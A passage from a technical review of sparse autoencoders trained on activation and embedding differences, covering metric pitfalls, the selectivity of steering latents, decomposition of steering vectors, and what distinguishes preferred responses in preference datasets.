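Joshi and colleagues had expected higher MCCs to go with better steering, but this result is evidence against a simple relationship. They conclude that the MCC alone is not enough to choose between models. More latents offer more candidate directions, so the best match may improve even if most latents become less consistent. The sparsity limit may also contribute, because it applies to the average absolute value per latent. A limit of 0.1 allows a total absolute value of 0.1 with one latent but about 230 with 2,304, so a larger SSAE has much more freedom to fit each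 difference.

### Pronouns in generated text

Joshi and colleagues used Bias in Bios to test the effect on generated text. They chose the decoder direction whose latent correlated most with the gender labels, and added it to the last token's activation at the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model openings about mostly male professions and counted the gendered pronouns in its continuations. With the SSAE's direction, female pronouns dominated by the time the strength reached 1, while Gemma Scope's direction needed a greater strength.

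The individual outputs include only three continuations for each opening and strength. For an opening about a physicist working late, all three unsteered continuations used male pronouns. At strength 1, one of the three used female pronouns, and at strength 2 all three did. At strength 5, one continuation used male pronouns and another switched to Japanese.

Steering changed the events described as well as the pronouns. For an opening about a chief executive making an announcement, the three unsteered continuations were about a temporary shutdown, job cuts and a new vision for healthcare. At strengths 0.5, 1 and 2, seven of the nine continuations were about the executive resigning, retiring or leaving. The SSAE's direction might contain something besides gender, or the shift might reflect an association in the model, since "resignation" may be a likely next word after "announced her".

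Steering at the final layer can't separate these explanations well, because the model then only normalises the altered activation and converts it into scores for the next token. The vector can therefore directly make "she" and "her" more likely, and the rest of the text follows from the words already chosen. The test shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the model uses it to represent gender in earlier layers.

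### When a high MCC misleads

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined when MCC and similar scores fail. They constructed codes with known flaws instead of training encoders, so they could attribute every misleading score to the metric. One of their examples uses two latents that each mix two concepts:

f₁ = c₁ + εc₂ and f₂ = εc₁ + c₂.

Both concepts have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other. Each latent's correlation with its own concept is then

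(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 when the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.99 when ρ is 0.9. The latents are equally mixed in both cases, so the near-perfect MCC for correlated concepts is misleading.

A latent that responds half as strongly to a second concept as to its own can score 0.89, so the SSAE's 0.90 on the correlated list does not rule out a substantial mixture. The ranking of methods is more reliable than the absolute score because the correlation between concepts was the same for all of them. But how much correlation raises the MCC depends on how a method mixes the concepts, so the size of the lead is also uncertain.

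A second problem is chance. With m latents of pure noise and n samples, the largest correlation with a given concept is roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

For 2,304 latents and the 100 to 200 samples in a word list, the formula gives 0.28 to 0.39. It can underestimate the score. At m/n = 0.5, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues report that random codes score 0.83, while the formula gives 0.48. They advise against trusting the MCC when m/n exceeds about 0.1, and the ratio exceeds 10 on the word lists.

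That threshold cannot hold for all sizes, because the formula depends on ln m and n rather than on the ratio of m to n. Ten latents with 100 samples give 0.21, but 1,000 latents with 10,000 samples give 0.04. A better check, which they also recommend, is to score random codes with the same numbers of latents and samples. The SSAE results do not include this baseline, so it is hard to judge how far a score such as 0.62 on refusal is above chance.

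The MCC can also be too low. If a code represents each concept with several latents, none of which is sufficient alone, the MCC reflects only the best one. In one experiment, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per concept to about 0.65 with ten, although the latents together still determined every concept.

### Four concepts with controlled correlation

Mueller and colleagues avoided the first two problems with a larger dataset. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has labels for four concepts:

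- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

For example, the sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. The researchers made topic and sentiment correlated by increasing the share of science sentences with positive sentiment in the training data.

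They picked the best latent for each concept value on the training sentences and measured its correlation with that value on the test sentences, so choosing among thousands of latents could not inflate the score by chance. The concepts were uncorrelated in the test sentences, so a latent that mixed several concepts could not score higher because those concepts tended to occur together.

Mueller and colleagues also tested the SSAE on random pairs, matching each sentence with another drawn at random and subtracting their activations. If the concepts' values are all equally common and independent, two random sentences differ in an average of 2.4 of the four concepts, as well as in many words.

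SSAEs and TopK SAEs generally had the highest MCCs among the SAEs trained on these sentences. Public SAEs trained on much more text did about as well. The SSAE scored higher than the public SAEs in Pythia-70M but not in Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes scored much higher than all the SAEs until the training correlation reached 0.9, when the probes' scores dropped sharply.

The SSAE's score stayed steady as the correlation rose from 0 to 1. Mueller and colleagues are only partly right that the theory predicts this. The theorem allows strong correlations but requires some pairs that change one concept without the other, and no such pairs exist when the correlation is complete. The labels also take only a few values, which violates the theorem's continuity condition. The steady scores are therefore an empirical success that the theorem does not guarantee.

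None of the SAEs came close to an MCC of 1, and Mueller and colleagues used a second set of metrics to find out why. Disentanglement measures whether each latent is informative about only one concept, and completeness measures whether each concept is concentrated in one latent. All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement and low on completeness. When probes were limited to a set number of latents, their performance generally levelled off only at about ten. The SAEs' main failure therefore seemed to be splitting concepts across latents rather than mixing concepts within a latent.

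The disentanglement score also needs some caution, because it can rise with the number of latents even when the code is fully mixed. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found that the score of such a code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of concepts. But Mueller and colleagues also scored the raw activations, which did not reach high disentanglement despite having hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A large number of dimensions is therefore not enough to explain the SAEs' scores.

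### Selectivity and independence

High disentanglement suggests that steering with one latent should change only one concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the latent most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its maximum value in the training data. They decoded the altered code and added back the original reconstruction error, so that only the steering would affect the result. They then used probes at the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of all 11 concept values.

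Two ratios summarise the changes. If Sᵢⱼ is the change in value j when steering with the latent for value i, then

selectivity of latent i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|.

Both sums include only values of other concepts, so for the "positive" latent they leave out "neutral" and "negative", which should change when sentiment does. Selectivity is low when a latent moves other concepts, and independence is low when latents for other concepts move the latent's own concept.

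Suppose steering with the "positive" latent changes the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3 and those of the eight values of voice, tense and domain by 1 each. Its selectivity is 3/8, or about 0.38. So selectivity can be below 1 even when every side effect is smaller than the intended effect. The ratio also counts some side effects twice, since a shift from present to past usually changes the log-odds of both tenses.

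The table gives the averages for SAEs trained with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia-70M independence | Pythia-70M selectivity | Gemma-2-2B independence | Gemma-2-2B selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
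| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering usually raised the intended concept, but it also changed many others. The SSAE's average selectivity in Gemma-2-2B was close to the example's 0.38, so a typical side effect was about a third as large as the intended effect. The TopK SAE was more selective than the SSAE in all four comparisons, although only the SSAE has an identifiability theorem.

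Individual latents varied widely around these averages. The SSAE's most selective latent in Pythia-70M reached 1.29 at a correlation of 0.9, and its most independent concept value in Gemma-2-2B reached 1.67 at 0.1. Both were higher than the best TopK results in the same settings. Someone who needs only one good steering vector might therefore find it with an SSAE, but would have to test the candidates.

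The differences in the table could come from the layer as well as from the type of SAE. Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer, as the SSAE's developers recommend, and the other SAEs on a middle layer. They report that the other SAEs tended to do worse at the final layer in pilot experiments, so each method was probably near its best setting.

A latent that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output, so they repeated the test with latents chosen by their estimated effect on a probe. The effects became much larger, but the side effects remained, and selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower.

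### Additive effects

Side effects might arise because one latent changes what another does. To check, Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents separately and then together. If steering with a sentiment latent raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2, and a domain latent raises them by 0.8, then steering with both should raise them by 2.8 unless the latents interact.

The sums explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the joint effects across the three kinds of SAE, both models, and steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum. Effects can be additive even when the latents are poorly selective. In the example, steering with the domain latent changes sentiment by 0.8, with or without steering with the sentiment latent.

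For the SSAE, additivity probably follows from the setup. Its encoder and decoder are affine, so changing two latents adds the sum of two vectors to the final-layer activation. If the probe is applied to that same activation, its log-odds before normalisation are a linear function of that activation, so the two effects must add up. Additivity is more informative for the other SAEs, because the steered activation passes through several nonlinear layers before reaching the probe.

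### Good recovery with poor selectivity

The MCC and selectivity measure different parts of an SAE. The MCC compares labels with the latents' values, which the encoder computes, while selectivity measures the effects of steering, which uses the decoder directions. So the length latent in the earlier example could match its labels perfectly, and steering with it could still change politeness.

A small encoder error can also become a larger steering error. Take the mixed latents from before, with f₁ = c₁ + 0.5c₂ and f₂ = 0.5c₁ + c₂, and suppose the decoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. Raising f₁ by 1 while holding f₂ fixed requires

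c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 1 and 0.5c₁ + c₂ = 0,

so c₁ rises by 1.33 and c₂ falls by 0.67. The side effect is half the size of the intended effect, even though the MCC is 0.89 for uncorrelated concepts. With more concepts, several such side effects can add up to more than the intended change.

Splitting also lowers selectivity, because if ten latents share a concept, steering with one of them may produce only part of the intended effect while its side effects are as large as before. For SAEs at a middle layer, the later layers can add side effects even if the decoder direction represents only the intended concept. For example, if a model has learned to associate science with good news, steering it toward science might also increase positive sentiment.

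That last explanation does not apply to the SSAE if the probes read the layer at which it steers. The change in the log-odds of value j is then

t wⱼ · dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the decoder direction, wⱼ holds the probe's weights for that value, and t is how far the latent moves. Side effects occur whenever dᵢ overlaps with the weights for another concept. The direction may contain that concept, or the probe may have weights along directions that hardly matter in ordinary sentences. Mueller and colleagues found that their probes performed at chance on concepts other than their own, but they checked this on ordinary activations, not steered ones. Weaker steering would not help, because t scales the intended effect and the side effects equally and cancels from the selectivity ratio.

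## Splitting a steering vector into parts

Mueller and colleagues tested latents against four concepts listed in advance. Researchers who build a steering vector from two large sets of text usually have no such list, because the sets can differ in many ways. Hiramatsu and colleagues treat the resulting difference-in-means vector as a mixture and train a difference SAE to find its parts.

A simpler approach would be to feed the steering vector to an SAE already trained on ordinary activations. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* gives two reasons why the result is misleading. A steering vector is unlike the activations in the SAE's training data, and it can have negative components along some of the SAE's directions, which the SAE cannot represent because its latents are never negative. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid the first problem by training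 on the individual differences that are averaged to make the steering vector. They reduce the second by always subtracting in the same order.

### Two contrasts

One contrast takes its positive texts from PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical research questions and answers, and its negative texts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Subtracting the general answers is meant to cancel whatever an assistant does on any topic and leave the medical content. The other contrast takes both sets from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses graded by how harmful they are. The positive texts have the most severe grade and the negative texts are safe, so the mean vector should represent "unsafe".

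Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from each dataset and used 80% for training. They ran the texts through Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and read the activations about halfway and three quarters of the way through each model. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of the two contrasts, two models and two depths, eight in total.

### From token activations to sixteen directions

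For each token activation in the positive texts, the method finds the negative activation with the highest cosine similarity and subtracts it. This is meant to cancel the token's contribution and keep the difference in context. Several positive activations may be matched to the same negative one. The search runs within batches of 512 instead of the whole dataset, to prevent a few negative activations from being matched to nearly every positive one.

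Because partners are shared, the differences may not average exactly to the difference-in-means vector, so the SAE may split a slightly different vector from the one it is meant to explain.

The SAE has 16 latents, and about 4 are active for each difference. It is a BatchTopK SAE with a ReLU, so it reconstructs each difference as a sum of a few decoder directions with positive coefficients. Hiramatsu and colleagues chose such a small SAE because they expected differences from one dataset to involve few concepts, which would make a large one redundant.

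They also left out the decoder bias and did not centre the data, so that the decoder directions alone have to rebuild each difference. A bias could otherwise absorb part of the mean difference. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found such absorption when they trained an SAE with one latent on artificial data with two independent features. The latent learned one feature, and the decoder bias absorbed the other at strength 0.2, which matched how often that feature occurred.

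The small code also has a drawback. When the two features in that experiment tended to occur separately, the single latent learned the first feature minus some of the second. Unsafe responses may well have this pattern, since a response about explosives is rarely also about misinformation. An SAE with too few latents could then learn an "explosives" direction that also pushes the model away from misinformation.

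Too few active latents can cause the same kind of mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from 50 features, with 11 present on average, and limited an SAE to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so training favoured the wrong directions. Nobody knows how many concepts change in a typical pair of medical and general tokens, and Hiramatsu and colleagues did not tune their limit of 4. An easy check is to measure how much the decoder directions overlap at different limits, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the least overlap when the limit was correct.

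### Naming and filtering the directions

The next step is to label a direction by steering with it. The model answers 10 general instructions with and without the direction added, and GPT-5.4 compares the answers and describes what changed. This gives labels such as "medical treatment and procedure jargon".

The steering is strong. The added vector is as long as the average negative activation at the middle layers and 0.8 times as long at the later layers. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns an activation by 45 degrees, which is enough to disrupt a model. The changes that judges later named included "repetitive gibberish text" and "nonsensical word salad".

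Hiramatsu and colleagues then filter all 16 directions, with language models acting as judges:

1. Several judges decide whether each label is relevant to the positive texts.
2. For the relevant labels, a judge rates steered answers to 128 new instructions from 0 to 2, according to how well they fit the label. A direction needs an average above 1.
3. The judges see all the remaining labels together and vote for those that describe distinct concepts. A direction needs more than half of the votes.

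The final vote removes duplicates, which judges can recognise only if they see more than one label at a time. Hiramatsu and colleagues consider the filter part of the method rather than a selection made afterwards, and say other applications may need different criteria.

Of the 128 directions across the eight settings, 36 were kept. The medical contrast gave directions for cell signalling, treatment, disease and research findings. The unsafe contrast gave directions for topics including cyberattacks, explosives, human trafficking and misinformation. The "unsafe" mean vector also contained a refusal component that counteracted it.

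### Scoring consistency

If a mean vector is a mixture, steering with it should introduce different concepts in different answers, while steering with a single part should introduce the same concept each time. To test this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the models on another 128 instructions at three strengths. For each instruction, a judge named the most prominent concept that steering had added. The researchers converted these names to text embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs.

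If identical concepts have a similarity of 1 and different ones a similarity of 0, a vector that always adds the same concept scores 1. A vector that adds two concepts equally often scores about 0.5, and one that adds four equally often scores about 0.24. Real embeddings are less clear-cut, but a higher score still means a narrower effect.

The table gives scores for the mean vector, the SAE, and two comparisons discussed below: randomly chosen training differences and directions from singular value decomposition (SVD). Each score except the mean vector's is an average over the directions that remained after filtering, and the number of those directions is in parentheses.

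| Contrast | Model and layer | Mean vector | SAE | Random differences | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Medical | Qwen, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
| Medical | Llama, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Medical | Llama, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) | 0.384 (7) |
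| Unsafe | Qwen, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) | 0.446 (4) |
| Unsafe | Llama, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe | Llama, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none | 0.385 (1) |

The SAE directions beat the mean vector in seven of the eight settings. The largest relative gap among the medical settings was at layer 23 of Llama, where the mean vector scored 0.143 and the SAE directions averaged 0.406, with scores ranging from 0.230 to 0.622.

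The exception was layer 13 of Qwen, where the unsafe mean vector scored 0.504 and the SAE directions averaged 0.438. Here the mean vector mostly added cyberattacks to the answers, so its effect was narrow even though the unsafe texts covered many kinds of harm. The best SAE direction still scored higher, at 0.573. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another random seed, the SAE directions scored higher than the mean vector in all eight settings, including this one (0.574 versus 0.505).

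The exception also shows a limit of the score, which measures how narrow an effect is. One of the four directions at layer 23 of Llama is labeled "frequent use of the word 'patients'". A direction that makes a model repeat a single word will score well, whether or not it represents a concept.

A low score may reflect a weak steering effect as well as a mixture. For the medical mean vector at layer 20 of Qwen, the judge's list includes "mouse model" and "immune response", but also "two horses" and "vacation day request". Odd entries like the last two look like details of individual answers, which the judge may have listed because it had to name something even when steering had no clear effect. The SAE directions had fewer such entries. For the disease direction, the judge named liver cirrhosis 10 times, diabetes 8 times and cancer 7 times.

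In a second test, which did not use the judge's descriptions, Hiramatsu and colleagues embedded each steered answer and its unsteered counterpart, subtracted one embedding from the other, and measured how similar these shifts were across instructions. In the medical contrast, the SAE directions again had more consistent effects on average than the mean vector at all three strengths. Shifts from different directions were much less similar than shifts from the same direction, so the directions have distinguishable effects on the text, although they need not be perpendicular in the model's activation space.

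### How much of the gain comes from the filter

The comparison so far is uneven because the SAE directions had to pass a filter that selects for consistent effects, and the mean vector did not. To measure the filter's contribution, Hiramatsu and colleagues drew 16 individual differences at random from the training data in each setting and put them through the same labelling and filtering in place of the SAE directions.

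Random differences survived the filter in seven settings and beat the mean vector in five of them, so the filter alone can produce much of the pattern. The SAE directions scored higher than the random ones in six of the seven, though the medical scores at layer 23 of Llama were close, at 0.406 and 0.389. In total, only 13 random differences survived, compared with 36 SAE directions. The number of usable directions is better evidence for the SAE than the scores are, because each random average includes at most three vectors.

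Individual differences are also a weak baseline, because each comes from one pair of tokens and contains everything particular to that pair, while an SAE direction is learned from thousands of pairs. A stronger control would cluster the differences and apply the same filter to each cluster's average, since Cornet and colleagues found that clustering alone can produce useful directions.

Another control would test whether adding any vector of the same length as the steering vector produces a nameable change. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of that length for this. Randomly chosen training differences cannot replace random vectors, because the differences already point from general text towards medical text, or from safe text towards unsafe text.

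### Singular value decomposition instead of an SAE

Singular value decomposition of uncentred differences gives the uncentred principal components described earlier, which are always perpendicular. Hiramatsu and colleagues took the top 16 directions and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary but matters for steering, so they tested each direction with both signs, giving 32 candidates per setting.

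SVD did as well as the SAE on consistency. It scored higher in five of the eight settings, and its average across all eight was 0.414, compared with 0.403 for the SAE. An SAE is therefore not the only way to find consistent parts of a steering vector.

However, the two methods found different concepts. In the unsafe contrast, the SAE directions mostly concerned kinds of harm, while SVD also gave "emphasis on empathy and mutual understanding" and "discussion of laws, regulations, and legal compliance". At layer 23 of Llama, the only SVD direction that survived concerned the word "online". The methods probably differ partly because half of the SVD candidates are reversed directions, some of which lead towards the safe texts. The SAE's latents cannot be negative, so its directions mostly lead towards the unsafe texts.

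Leaving the data uncentred affects SVD and SAEs differently. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, prove that the first singular vector lies close to the mean when the mean is long enough relative to how unevenly the data vary around it. Suppose the mean difference has length 3, and the differences vary only in one perpendicular direction, with variance 4. The mean's squared length, 9, exceeds 4, so the first singular vector points along the mean. If the mean had length 1, the first singular vector would point in the perpendicular direction. In the first case, SVD returns the mean difference unsplit and forces every other direction to be perpendicular to it. Centring first, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does with differences between a fine-tuned model and its base, avoids this but removes whatever all the differences have in common.

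The methods diverged further when Hiramatsu and colleagues allowed more directions in the unsafe contrast at layer 13 of Qwen:

| Latents or singular vectors | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE score | 0.438 | 0.478 | 0.538 | 0.559 |
| SAE directions that survived | 7 | 8 | 18 | 33 |
| SVD score | 0.384 | 0.375 | 0.346 | 0.348 |
| SVD directions that survived | 7 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

With more latents, the SAE split the data more finely. A single cyberattack direction at 16 latents became separate directions for malware, software vulnerabilities, denial-of-service attacks and other forms of attack at 64. SVD can't do this, because computing more singular vectors leaves the earlier ones unchanged and only adds directions that account for less of the data.

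The number of latents partly determines what counts as one part of the vector. The score cannot determine the right number, because narrower concepts score higher almost by definition. Hiramatsu and colleagues used 16, the lowest-scoring choice, in the main experiments because every extra direction adds to the cost of the judges. They say 16 was enough to support their claims but don't claim it was best.

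The SVD results also give an idea of how much the filter varies. The first 16 singular vectors are the same whether 16 or 64 are requested, so the larger test included every candidate from the smaller one. Yet "discussion of urban infrastructure and public places" passed the filter only in the smaller test. Either the judges labelled the same direction differently the second time, or they voted differently when they saw more candidates.

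### Rebuilding the mean vector

If the decoder directions are parts of the mean vector, the SAE should be able to rebuild it. The mean vectors were much shorter than the individual differences, and Hiramatsu and colleagues first scaled them up to the average length of the training data. The scaling matters because the encoder leaves a latent at zero if it falls below a threshold. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, ranging from 0.94 to 0.97.

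A short mean indicates that the differences point in many directions. If many differences of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of r with one another, their mean has a length of about √r, so a mean of length 0.2 would imply an average similarity of about 0.04. The differences could point in different directions because different concepts changed in different pairs, or because of noise or poorly matched tokens.

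The high similarity of 0.96 is weak evidence that the parts are concepts. Rebuilding the mean used 9 to 14 of the 16 latents, while an individual difference used about 4. Averaging alone would produce the higher count, whatever the latents represent, because the average of many codes is non-zero wherever any of them is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also showed in a toy experiment that an SAE with mixed directions can reconstruct its data better than one with the true directions.

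All 36 latents that survived filtering across the eight settings were active in the reconstruction. Each setting had at least nine active latents, so more than half of the latents that rebuilt the mean vectors had failed the filter. Some of these may duplicate a survivor, and others may be noise or have no clear label. The named concepts are therefore only some of the parts of the mean vector, and Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim to have found them all.

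They also don't claim that the parts are unique. With the second seed, 43 directions survived instead of 36. The same broad subjects appeared again, such as signalling pathways and disease in the medical contrast, but they were divided into different numbers of directions, with different boundaries. One surviving "medical" direction had the label "fabricated factual details".

### Whether the nearest neighbour isolates a concept

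Statisticians use matching to compare treated people with similar untreated people. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, warns against matching on anything the treatment may have affected. Token matching breaks this rule because the contrast between medical and general text affects the whole activation, including the entries that determine the nearest neighbour. The closest partner may therefore share part of the target, and subtraction removes that part.

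Distances also become less useful as the number of variables grows. Stuart reports that one standard distance works well with fewer than eight variables, but an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries. This is a reason to check the pairs, though not proof that cosine similarity fails here, since Stuart's result concerns a different distance. For example, one could count how often the two tokens are the same word and how often the method reuses each negative activation. Stuart recommends checking both match quality and reuse.

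Some tokens probably have no good partner. A protein name in a medical answer may have no counterpart in a batch of general instructions, but the method still subtracts the closest activation it finds. Much of the difference then reflects the identity of the word. This could explain why so many of the medical labels mention "terminology" or "jargon", although a direction for a medical topic would also bring in medical words. Statisticians often set a maximum distance and discard cases with no match within it, and this method could easily do the same.

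Better matching would not remove confounds either. PubMedQA and Alpaca differ in style and in the kind of question asked, as well as in subject. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the differences that commonly end up in steering vectors. The direction for "research studies and findings" could be part of what makes a text medical, or it could come from the choice of a research dataset. Adding research texts from other fields to the negative set would help distinguish these two explanations.

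Hiramatsu and colleagues did not train an SAE on randomly paired tokens for comparison, so it is unknown how much the matching contributed. The results suggest that the pairs contain enough regular structure for an SAE to find directions with narrow effects, but they do not establish that any one pair isolates a concept.

### Labels that come from steering

The labels describe what a model wrote when steered, and the filter and the consistency score both steer with the same directions again. Each stage uses new instructions, which makes the test less circular. A label based on 10 instructions is rated on how well it fits the answers to 128 others, so a high rating means that the label predicts the effect of steering on instructions that weren't used to write it. This is useful evidence for someone who wants to control a model's output.

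Steering with a direction reveals little about the texts the direction came from. A direction labelled "medical treatment" makes the model write about treatment, but its latent might be active on training pairs that have nothing to do with treatment. Reading the pairs on which each latent is most active would test this without any steering. If those pairs matched the label, that would be much stronger evidence that the SAE had found a concept in the data.

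The judges also all came from the GPT-5.4 family. These models wrote the labels, rated them, chose among them and named the concepts for the consistency score, so a shared bias toward medical themes, for instance, would affect every stage. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human annotations for comparison and did not measure how often the judges agreed. The embedding test is more independent, but it too used only directions the judges had accepted.

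*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a stricter check, with behaviours defined before any steering takes place. A separate judge rates each behaviour without knowing which vector produced the answer. A set of test prompts qualifies only if steering towards a behaviour changes the ratings for that behaviour, and by at least 1.5 times as much as for any other. A similar test could compare how much a direction labelled "disease" changes disease content with how much it changes treatment content, research style and general fluency. This would measure the direction's selectivity, which a consistency score cannot do, because a direction that always adds disease content and always makes the text less coherent is perfectly consistent.

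## Differences between paired responses in preference data

Developers of chat models collect preference data, in which each entry has a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response someone preferred. They use the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chat model to write responses that score well. The labels don't include the reasons for the choices, and the two responses usually differ in many ways. Movva and colleagues train a difference SAE on the pairs to find out how the responses differ, then test which differences predict the label. Their names for the SAE's directions come from reading the pairs, whereas Hiramatsu and colleagues named directions by steering a model.

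### What cancels between two responses

Movva and colleagues convert each response into a text embedding with 1,536 entries and subtract one embedding from the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices, gives a reason to use the difference. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, write φ(a) for the embedding of response a and assume that a person values it at θ · φ(a), a weighted sum of its entries. The probability of choosing a over a′ is then

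σ(θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(a′)) = σ(θ · [φ(a) − φ(a′)]),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Whatever the two embeddings share has no effect on the choice, so under this model subtraction loses nothing that could explain it.

Two answers about a trip to Rome both discuss Rome, so subtracting one response's activations from the other's should cancel most of the prompt's content. Less of it cancels when only one response engages with the prompt. If one response discusses abortion and the other declines to, the difference contains the topic as well as the refusal. This may be why the SAE for PRISM, a dataset with many contentious prompts, has a latent for giving substantive information about abortion. That latent is active in only 4% of pairs.

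The features that remain in the difference also depend on how the responses were produced. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and its latents mostly concern style, tone and refusal. The responses in another dataset, Community Alignment, came from one model prompted to express diverse values, and its latents concern subjects such as sustainability, luxury and technology. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the SAE cannot learn a latent for formality, and the labels contain no information about whether people prefer formal responses.

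### A separate embedding model

The embeddings come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, not from the person, language model or reward model whose choices the researchers want to explain. A latent for emojis therefore shows that the responses differ in their use of emojis and that the embedding model represents this difference, but not that a reward model has a direction for emojis. Researchers also can't steer the reward model with the latent's decoder direction, because it lies in the embedding model's vector space. To test causation, they have to change the texts or the labels.

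The embeddings may also lack the information that decided a choice. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) avoids this problem by applying SAEs to a reward model's internal representations, which also lets researchers intervene inside the model without retraining it.

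### Thirty-two signed latents

Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of seven datasets. Each SAE has 32 latents, about 4 of which are active per pair. The loss also requires the first 8 latents to reconstruct the difference on their own, which encourages a mixture of broad and narrow latents.

The order of the two responses is random, which keeps the average difference near zero. The latents can be negative, so a positive value means the first response has more of some property, and a negative value means the second does. When the SAE used a ReLU instead, it learned redundant pairs of opposing latents.

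The choice of how many latents to use is partly subjective. On Community Alignment, 32 latents gave 24 distinct concepts and 128 latents gave 72, but a larger share of the 128 were redundant. Across the datasets, larger SAEs did not predict the labels any better.

Naming a latent takes three steps:

1. GPT-5 reads five pairs on which the latent has a large value and describes how the responses differ. It does this five times with different pairs.
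2. For each description, GPT-5-mini reads 300 other pairs on which the latent is active and decides which response fits better: the first (+1), the second (−1) or neither (0).
3. The correlation between these decisions and the latent's values is the description's fidelity. The best of the five descriptions survives if its fidelity is statistically significant after a correction for testing many latents.

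An average of 19.6 of the 32 latents passed, compared with 12.7 of the 32 embedding entries with the highest variance and 4.9 of the top 32 principal components of the differences.

The test is lenient, though. With 300 pairs and 32 latents, a description needs a correlation of only about 0.18 to pass, which accounts for about 3% of the variance in the latent's values. The SAE latents' mean fidelity was 0.33, or about 11% of the variance. These figures understate how good the descriptions are because the three-way decisions are coarse, but a latent can pass and still respond to much that its name leaves out. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs across a range of values.

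Some annotators in Community Alignment had explained their choices, which allowed a more independent check. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four active latents, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive latents.

### Predicting the preferred response

To test how well the latents predict preferences, Movva and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to them. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. They compared this regression with one fitted to the full embedding difference and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B.

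| Dataset | SAE latents | Embedding difference | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the latents achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. About two thirds of the remaining gap comes from the embeddings and a third from the SAE. The gap was largest on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm, where the embedding difference scored 0.142 below the reward model and the SAE lost another 0.060. Leaving out the prompt may explain part of this gap, since adding terms for the interaction between prompt and response raised the embeddings' score on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674. Averaged over datasets, the gain was less than 0.01.

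Movva and colleagues also estimated each latent's association with the label separately, controlling only for the difference in length. On LMArena, where users compare chatbots, the predicted win rate of a response was 19 percentage points higher when it had more Markdown formatting than the other response, and 31 points lower when it refused the request. In Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points on average, but annotators disagreed, and an estimated 18% preferred prose.

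### Language models as judges

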